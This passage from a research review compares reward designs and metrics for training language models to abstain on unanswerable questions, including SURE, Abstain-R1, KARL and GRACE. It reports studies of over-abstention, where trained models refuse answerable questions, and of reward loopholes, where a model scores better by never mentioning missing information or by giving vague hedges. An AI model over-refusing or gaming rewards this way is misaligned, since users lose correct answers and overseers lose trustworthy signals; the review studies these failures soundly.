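Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their trace to identify missing information on unanswerable questions. The rest gave them room to estimate the missing number or try another solution. Their reward, called SURE, therefore penalizes whatever the model writes after first mentioning the gap:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{correct} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n-k}{n}$$

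Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer or abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence in which a judge model finds a remark that information is missing. If the judge finds no such remark in the first 1,000 tokens, there is no penalty.

Suppose the model notices in sentence 5 that the Bauer passage is missing. It earns a reward of 0.92 if it stops after sentence 6 and abstains, 0.63 if it continues to sentence 20 and then abstains, and 0.13 if it continues and names a unit. But a model that names a unit without ever mentioning the missing passage earns 0.5. As with Judge-Then-Solve, an unsupported answer earns more if the trace doesn't mention the problem. The model could also raise its reward by mentioning the problem later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention stayed in about the same place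 or moved earlier.

The SURE experiments trained three models with about 4 billion parameters (Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Nemotron 3 Nano) and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. On average, SURE raised correct abstention by 17.5 points (the abstract gives 14.7%), shortened traces by 44%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points.

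The shorter traces probably didn't cause the improvement in abstention. The next table compares SURE with two simpler rewards. The first two columns of results cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, without its subjective and false-premise questions. The last column covers all four models on both test sets.

| Reward | Correct abstention | Correct answers | Trace length, unanswerable questions |
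|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69% | 72% | 1,261 tokens |
| Correctness only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 tokens |
| Correctness with a length penalty | 84% | 64% | 243 tokens |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 tokens |

Rewarding only correctness raised abstention by twice as much as SURE did but barely shortened the traces. The labeled unanswerable questions therefore seem to explain most of the gain in abstention. SURE's advantage is that it halves the amount of text without losing correct answers, which matters when the model runs on a phone or a hospital's own machine.

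One set of results in the paper suggests a larger loss of accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, it lists Phi-4-mini trained with SURE at 92.2% correct after 100 steps and 72.9% after 200, and Qwen3 at 95.4% after 20 steps and 76.2% after 200. These drops are hard to reconcile with an average loss of 3 points, so the figures may come from different test sets. Anyone training with this reward should check accuracy on easy questions throughout the run.

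### Training a model to say what is missing

A fixed abstention phrase doesn't show whether the model identified what information was missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to name the missing information. One problem gives $\cos(\arctan(x)) = x$ and requires the value of $x^2 + y$. A good reply abstains and explains that the problem doesn't define $y$.

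The model first learns from 4,600 traces that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for answerable and unanswerable questions. It then trains with GRPO on the mathematics problems by Shi and colleagues, about 30% of which are unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model gets 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a 3-billion-parameter judge model rates its explanation as matching the recorded one. On an answerable problem, it gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for abstaining. It gets a further point for using the correct format on either kind of problem.

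The table shows results on a test set drawn mainly from the same AbstentionBench datasets as the supervised examples. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly identified what was missing.

| Version | Correct answers | Over-abstention | Correct abstention | Named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
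| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both stages, no reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both stages, no penalty for over-abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Both stages, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
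| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Longer supervised training only | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to abstain but rarely said what evidence was missing. Supervised training taught it to do so, and reinforcement learning then strengthened that skill. The reward for identifying the missing evidence added only about 5 points.

Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's rate of correct abstention from 9.4% to 59.2%. An abstention counted only if the model wrote "I don't know" in the required format, so much of its failure without the examples came from not having been shown what kind of reply to give.

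Abstain-R1 is more accurate on answerable questions than the untrained model, and in that sense it preserves performance, as Liang and colleagues say. But a version trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% correctly, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1, so learning to abstain eliminated more than half of the accuracy gain that training could have produced.

Reinforcement learning isn't clearly better than more supervised training, either. Abstain-R1 and the longer supervised run both score about 63% when correct answers and correct abstentions are averaged. The supervised model abstains more and answers less. Its training also needs a large model to write traces for all the extra questions.

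The gains were much smaller on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test not used in training. Correct abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and over-abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

This method should be easy to adapt to supplied documents. A trainer who removes the Bauer passage already knows that the explanation should mention that no passage identifies the lead of *24* or that character's unit. GRACE doesn't reward naming the missing fact, so adding this check would make it harder for a model to earn points with a stock phrase.

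*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains a model to ask for the missing fact and then use it. Its method, GRIL, mixes complete and incomplete problems. If the model asks for clarification on an incomplete problem, it earns a reward and receives the missing fact. It earns another reward if it then solves the problem correctly. If it instead tries to answer without asking, it receives negative feedback and can try again, but the reward for asking shrinks with each turn. If it asks about a complete problem, it receives feedback that the question was unnecessary.

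The second reward encourages the model to request information even when it could end the exchange by abstaining. It also tests whether the model can use the information it requested. In a system that answers from documents, the request could start another search, and the model would abstain only if that search also failed.

### Do longer traces help a small model?

The OCC-RAG results seem to contradict much of this research. In those tests, turning on reasoning mode alone raised Qwen3 0.6B's correct abstention from 6.3% to 70.0%. But when Kirichenko and colleagues cut off a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces at between 512 and 4,096 tokens, they found that longer traces raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

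Model size may be part of the explanation. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about what a robot sees. Adding reasoning slightly improved abstention in models with about 2 billion parameters and reduced it in those with 8 to 32 billion. The smallest Qwen3 also had the most room to improve, since it almost never abstained without reasoning.

The task probably matters more. To find that a MuSiQue question lacks evidence, a model has to follow links between passages, which a small model can hardly do without a reasoning trace. When a mathematics problem is missing a number, the gap is often visible right away, and further reasoning mostly gives the model chances to invent the number.

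Comparisons of trace length can also confuse cause and effect. A model that abstains has no solution to write out, so abstaining itself shortens the trace. Cutting a trace off avoids this problem, but a model that hasn't yet reached an answer may then abstain for that reason alone.

The OCC-RAG figures don't show whether reasoning mode also increased over-abstention. But a gain of more than 60 points is a good reason to keep some reasoning in a model of this size. The trace needs to be long enough to check each fact the question depends on. If one is missing, the model should name it and stop.

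## What abstention costs in correct answers

Any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, so a drop in wrong answers means little unless we also know how many correct answers were lost.

### Four measures

Let $T$, $U$ and $F$ be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, abstains on and gets wrong. They add up to 1, and unsupported answers count as wrong.

- Coverage is $1-U$.
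- The error among answered questions is $F/(1-U)$.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: correct answers when the evidence is sufficient, and abstentions when it isn't.
- The Rely score is $(1-U)(1-F)+UT$.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Rely score for questions without documents, meant to discourage both reckless answering and constant abstention. The score simplifies to $T+U(1-U)$, where $T$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $U$ is the share on which the model abstains. Each abstention therefore counts as a fraction of a correct answer equal to the model's coverage, which is 0.9 if it answers 90% of questions and 0.1 if it answers 10%.

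The next table applies the measures to five invented systems. Each gets 100 questions, 60 with sufficient evidence and 40 without.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Error among answered | Balanced accuracy | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 45 | 44 | 11 | 20% | 77.5% | 69.6 |
| Careless | 46 | 32 | 22 | 32% | 78.3% | 67.8 |
| Timid | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0% | 54.2% | 9.8 |
| Answers everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 41.7% | 50.0 |
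| Withholds a random fifth | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 43.3% | 56.0 |

The system that answers everything has the highest coverage, and the timid system has the lowest error rate among the questions it answers but is nearly useless. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the careless system than for the selective one, although the careless system gives only one more correct answer and twice as many wrong ones. Both abstain correctly on 32 questions. When the evidence is sufficient, the selective system abstains on 12 questions and gets 3 wrong, while the careless one gets 14 wrong. Balanced accuracy counts an abstention on these questions as the same failure as a wrong answer.

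The Rely score rises from 50 to 56 when a system withholds a fifth of its answers at random, so a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment about when to abstain. The score also undervalues correct abstentions when documents are involved. A perfect system would answer 60 of these questions and abstain on the other 40, but its Rely score would be only 84.

### How bad a wrong answer has to be

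A more direct method is to decide how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ measures harm to the user, although the same symbol stood for a penalty in the training rewards. A model's average value per question is then $T-\lambda F$.

*KARL* reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, without documents. The answer-only reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The fixed reward uses TruthRL's values of 1, 0 and −1. KARL's own reward depends on whether any rollout in the group was correct.

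| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Error among answered | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 58.8% | 44.3 |
| Answer-only reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 56.3 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28.1% | 66.8 |
| Fixed reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 24.8% | 59.8 |

Compared with the answer-only model, KARL gives 136 fewer correct answers and 270 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. The two are equally good when

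$$\lambda = \frac{56.3-42.7}{43.7-16.7} = \frac{13.6}{27.0} \approx 0.5$$

KARL is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. Switching from KARL to the fixed reward loses another 78 correct answers and removes only 52 wrong ones, so it is better only when $\lambda$ is above 7.8/5.2, or 1.5. When $\lambda$ is about 3.0, the fixed-reward model has a net value of zero, and above that, always abstaining would be better than using any of the four.

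Suppose a correct answer saves an employee five minutes of searching and a wrong one takes fifteen minutes to discover and repair, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 3. The answer-only model would then lose 0.75 points per question, KARL would lose 0.07, and the fixed-reward model would roughly break even, so none of them would be worth using.

The upper break-even point is less precise than it looks because it is the ratio of two small differences. If each difference were off by one percentage point, in opposite directions, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1. The break-even point also depends on which alternatives are available. Another version of KARL used the simple reward for 75% of the first-stage questions instead of 50%. It answered 39.3% of the test questions correctly and 13.7% incorrectly, which makes it the best choice for $\lambda$ between about 1.1 and 2.0. The fixed reward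 would then be worth choosing only between 2.0 and 3.0.

Ranking models by $T-\lambda F$ gives the same order as ranking them by $T+\alpha U$, with $\alpha=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The second formula is the general Rely score, in which users choose $\alpha$ to suit their tolerance for errors. The usual Rely score sets $\alpha$ to each model's own coverage instead, which amounts to a $\lambda$ of about 1.5 for KARL and 0.9 for the fixed reward, so it applies a different penalty for wrong answers to each model. Strangely, the fixed-reward model's usual Rely score would also fall from 59.8 to 57.6 if the model abstained on every question it now gets wrong.

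Whether KARL or the fixed reward does better on Qwen2.5-7B depends on the measure. KARL answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the fixed reward. KARL's Rely score is almost twice as high, at 51.3 against 26.0. But if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one ($\lambda=1$), the fixed reward scores 6.8 points per 100 questions and KARL only 2.1.

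### When the search usually succeeds

The number of correct answers that a document-based system loses to abstention training also depends on how often the evidence is missing. On QASPER, Zhao and colleagues found that prompted Qwen3-4B answered 78.8% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 42.2% of the unanswerable ones. After training with GRACE, it answered 74.3% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 74.9% of the unanswerable ones. Suppose a document assistant with these rates receives 1,000 questions.

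| Evidence missing | Model | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Right outputs | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prompted | 749 | 21 | 770 | 29 |
| 5% | GRACE | 705 | 37 | 743 | 13 |
| 40% | Prompted | 473 | 169 | 642 | 231 |
| 40% | GRACE | 446 | 300 | 745 | 100 |

At 5%, GRACE removes 16 unsupported answers and loses 44 correct ones, so an unsupported answer would have to do about 2.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 40%, it removes 131 and loses 27, and the break-even point falls to 0.2. By right outputs alone, GRACE is ahead once the evidence is missing for more than about 12% of questions. (These break-even points leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, which the published figures don't separate from over-abstentions.)

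Balanced accuracy can't show this reversal because it weights both kinds of question equally. GRACE leads on it by 74.6% to 60.5%, whatever the real share of each kind. An organization can estimate its own share of answerable questions by running its search program on a sample of real questions and checking how often the results contain the answer.

The same reversal appears in published totals. On HotpotQA with a keyword search, which missed the marked evidence for 57% of questions, Qwen3-4B gave the right output 64.2% of the time after training with either Trust-Align or ARENA. When the same two models were given results from a better search program, which missed the evidence for only 17% of questions, the Trust-Align model's total fell to 27.0% and the ARENA model's rose to 80.8%. Their relative scores depended on the quality of the search because the Trust-Align model abstains on nearly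 every question, while the ARENA model answers nearly all of them.

If the search always found the evidence, abstention training could only do harm or improve the model's reading. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models exactly the marked passages, correct answers on QASPER fell from 83.6% for the prompted Qwen3-4B to 76.4% with GRACE. But GRACE doesn't always reduce correct answers. Qwen's stayed level on HotpotQA, and Llama's rose by 7 points on QASPER.

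### New subjects and new search programs

*KARL* trained its models only on Natural Questions and then tested them on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge), all without documents. The next table gives Llama's correct and wrong shares and the range of $\lambda$ in which KARL beats both alternatives.

| Test | Answer-only reward | KARL | Fixed reward | KARL best, Llama | KARL best, Qwen |
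|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.3 / 43.7 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.8 |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 / 23.2 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 0.6–2.8 | 0.7–1.4 |
| BioASQ | 66.0 / 34.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 0.3–3.4 | 1.0–1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.4 / 17.6 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 0.4–9.0 | 0.2–1.6 |

For Llama, KARL's advantage over the fixed reward grew on unfamiliar questions, mainly because the fixed reward made the model abstain too often there. On BioASQ, the fixed reward produced 18.7 points fewer correct answers than KARL and 5.5 points fewer wrong ones. This pattern did not appear with Qwen, for which KARL is the best choice on BioASQ only in a very narrow range. Supervised fine-tuning transferred worst. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, Llama abstained on 87.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions, and its correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

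Training to abstain can also reduce correct answers on reasoning tasks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, both rewards kept Llama's and Qwen's rates of correct answers within about 2.5 points of the prompted models' rates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the fixed reward lowered Llama's correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4% and Qwen's from 67.5% to 61.5%. Qwen's wrong answers fell by only 3.8 points, less than its 6-point loss in correct answers. KARL's largest loss in correct answers on these problems was 1.8 points.

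How much a model abstains also depends on the questions it trains on. When *KARL* used only questions that the untrained Llama got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and was wrong on 51.0%. When it used only questions that the untrained Llama got right about 10% of the time, the results were close to those from training on the standard mix.

In the main test, which used a search program that compared meaning, training GRACE on QASPER barely changed the results on HotpotQA when documents were provided. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with two other search programs. Each cell gives Qwen3-4B's correct answers and correct abstentions on HotpotQA.

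| Search program | Prompted | Trained on QASPER | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 92.2% / 57.2% | 90.3% / 60.1% | 93.6% / 61.1% |
| Meaning | 89.5% / 60.8% | 90.9% / 59.3% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
| Meaning, then re-ranked | 90.3% / 59.8% | 89.6% / 55.2% | 92.0% / 62.1% |

Training on QASPER brought no clear benefit with the other two programs either. Training on HotpotQA itself helped modestly with all three. Changing the search program therefore seems to matter less than changing the subject and question type. GRACE's gains on QASPER held up well across search programs, with correct abstentions between 74.9% and 77.2%.

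Abstention learned on one dataset may be harder to transfer to another in the smallest models. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) left a language model unchanged and trained a small added component to choose an answer or "cannot answer". With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a component trained on one set of commonsense questions detected only 8% of the unanswerable cases in another. A component trained on MuSiQue abstained on 70% and 91% of the answerable questions in the two commonsense sets. Both failures disappeared at 7 billion parameters. The same pattern may not apply when the whole model is trained, but it is a reason to test a 1-billion-parameter model on new material before trusting results from a larger one.

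Qwen3-4B kept its general knowledge after GRACE's training. It scored 66.0% on 11 multiple-choice exam subjects before training and 66.1% or 67.6% after, depending on the training dataset. But a test like this may not detect over-abstention if it doesn't offer abstention as an option.

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) shows how much a test without an abstention option can miss. Rath fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary instructions plus a small share (1% to 7%) of multiple-choice examples in which "unknown" was the right choice. On easy science questions with four options, the trained models were right 68–77% of the time, compared with 76% for the original model. Rath then added a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct. The trained models chose it 63–95% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. They had learned to tend to choose an abstention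 option when one was offered.

Pairing each "unknown" example with a closely matched answerable one, at 5% of the data, reduced the rate to 36% in supervised fine-tuning, which is still far too high. Varying the format of the examples prevented the behavior on other question sets, but the resulting model also did not keep the original's useful abstentions.

### Why figures from different papers don't line up

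Differences in scoring alone make it unreliable to rank this field's methods in one table. GRACE raised Qwen3-4B's correct answers on QASPER from 0.0% to 27.1% when scored by exact match with the recorded answer, but lowered them from 78.8% to 74.3% when a judge model scored the same replies. The prompted model had usually been right, but in different words from the recorded answer. A looser rule, such as OCC-RAG's check for the recorded answer anywhere in the reply, can count wrong replies as correct, because a long reply can mention the answer without giving it.

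Automatic scoring can reward a model for abstaining when the answer was available. *Eywa* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI agents, reports that one common scorer can give credit for abstaining if the recorded answer doesn't appear word for word in the retrieved text, even though a paraphrase there may have answered the question.

Judge models avoid some of these problems but differ in strictness. Zhang and colleagues, who compared abstention training with withholding uncertain answers afterwards, checked five judges against human labels. Each judge matched the human labels on at least 90% of replies. But on 100 replies from an untrained model, gpt-oss-20b rejected 8 answers that people had accepted and wrongly accepted none, while Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 7 and rejected none that people had accepted. Measured accuracy on the same replies would therefore differ by 15 points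 between the two judges, which is more than the difference in correct answers between KARL and the answer-only reward.

Papers also define abstention differently. RSRR's tests accept only the string "NO-RES" between the right tags. *KARL* counts any reply containing a phrase such as "I don't know", including one that predicted a rise in the chicken population and then added that it didn't know the exact outcome. Checking for phrases first makes sense because training encouraged vague replies when a single judge sorted them into correct, wrong and abstained. Vague replies counted as correct if they included the answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so they were never penalized as errors. Zhao and colleagues also accept an answer from memory if it comes with a warning.

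*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) classifies hedged replies, which admit a gap and then offer related information, separately from answers and abstentions. Its system of five cooperating model agents, which answers questions about Korean policy reports, often hedged on unanswerable questions. A plain search-and-answer system abstained on them without hedging, but it also abstained on about a fifth of the answerable questions. The comparison would favor the five-agent system if hedges counted as abstentions and the plain system if they counted as answers. Because the test had only ten unanswerable questions, it is more useful as a warning about scoring than as evidence of which system is better.

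Some replies also deny that the subject exists. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about additions to the game Minecraft newer than the documents supplied. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that no such item exists and so it would give none. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures to abstain. When they counted them as abstentions instead, their findings about retrieval held, but their findings about the effects of reasoning mode and model release date changed.

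*DeclineCraft* takes its 300 unanswerable questions from wiki pages created after the cutoff date for the search collection, so the evidence is missing for a natural reason. In many other tests, someone removed the evidence, and a model can do well by recognizing traces of the removal. OCC-RAG and RSRR both train on such contexts and test on contexts made in much the same way. However, the models in *DeclineCraft* may also use their memory, so it doesn't test answering from the documents alone. GRACE's main test uses real search failures, but some of its labels may be wrong because another passage contains the missing fact.

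Training details can matter as much as the method. Using the same fixed reward, Llama model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that answered 77.5% of the test questions, while the one in *KARL*'s table answered 46.4%. Another paper could cite either figure as the "TruthRL result". Zhang and colleagues let the model reason first and trained for eight passes over 10,000 questions, while *KARL* used one pass over 19,200 without reasoning.

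Zhang and colleagues compare models at the same coverage, so a model can't look more accurate just by answering fewer questions. In their tests on Natural Questions, Llama trained with R-Tuning answered 57.2% of questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. At the same coverage, a Llama trained only for accuracy, with a separate estimator to withhold its least certain answers, got 28.3% wrong. KARL's error rate of 28.1% at 59.4% coverage is close to that of this simpler approach, but the judges and training differed, so the similarity shows only that a direct comparison would be worth running.

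Chance also affects these results. GRACE's 66.2% for correct abstentions on HotpotQA comes from a single training run and only 204 questions, a sample size that gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. With five or six re-ranked passages, the search failed so rarely that only about two dozen questions were unanswerable, so each one moved the abstention rate by 4 or 5 points. Abstentions can also change between runs of the same model, even without further training. When Rath ran OLMo-2-1B twice with different random seeds on questions that invite stereotypes, 27% of the abstentions from one run became stereotyped answers in the other.
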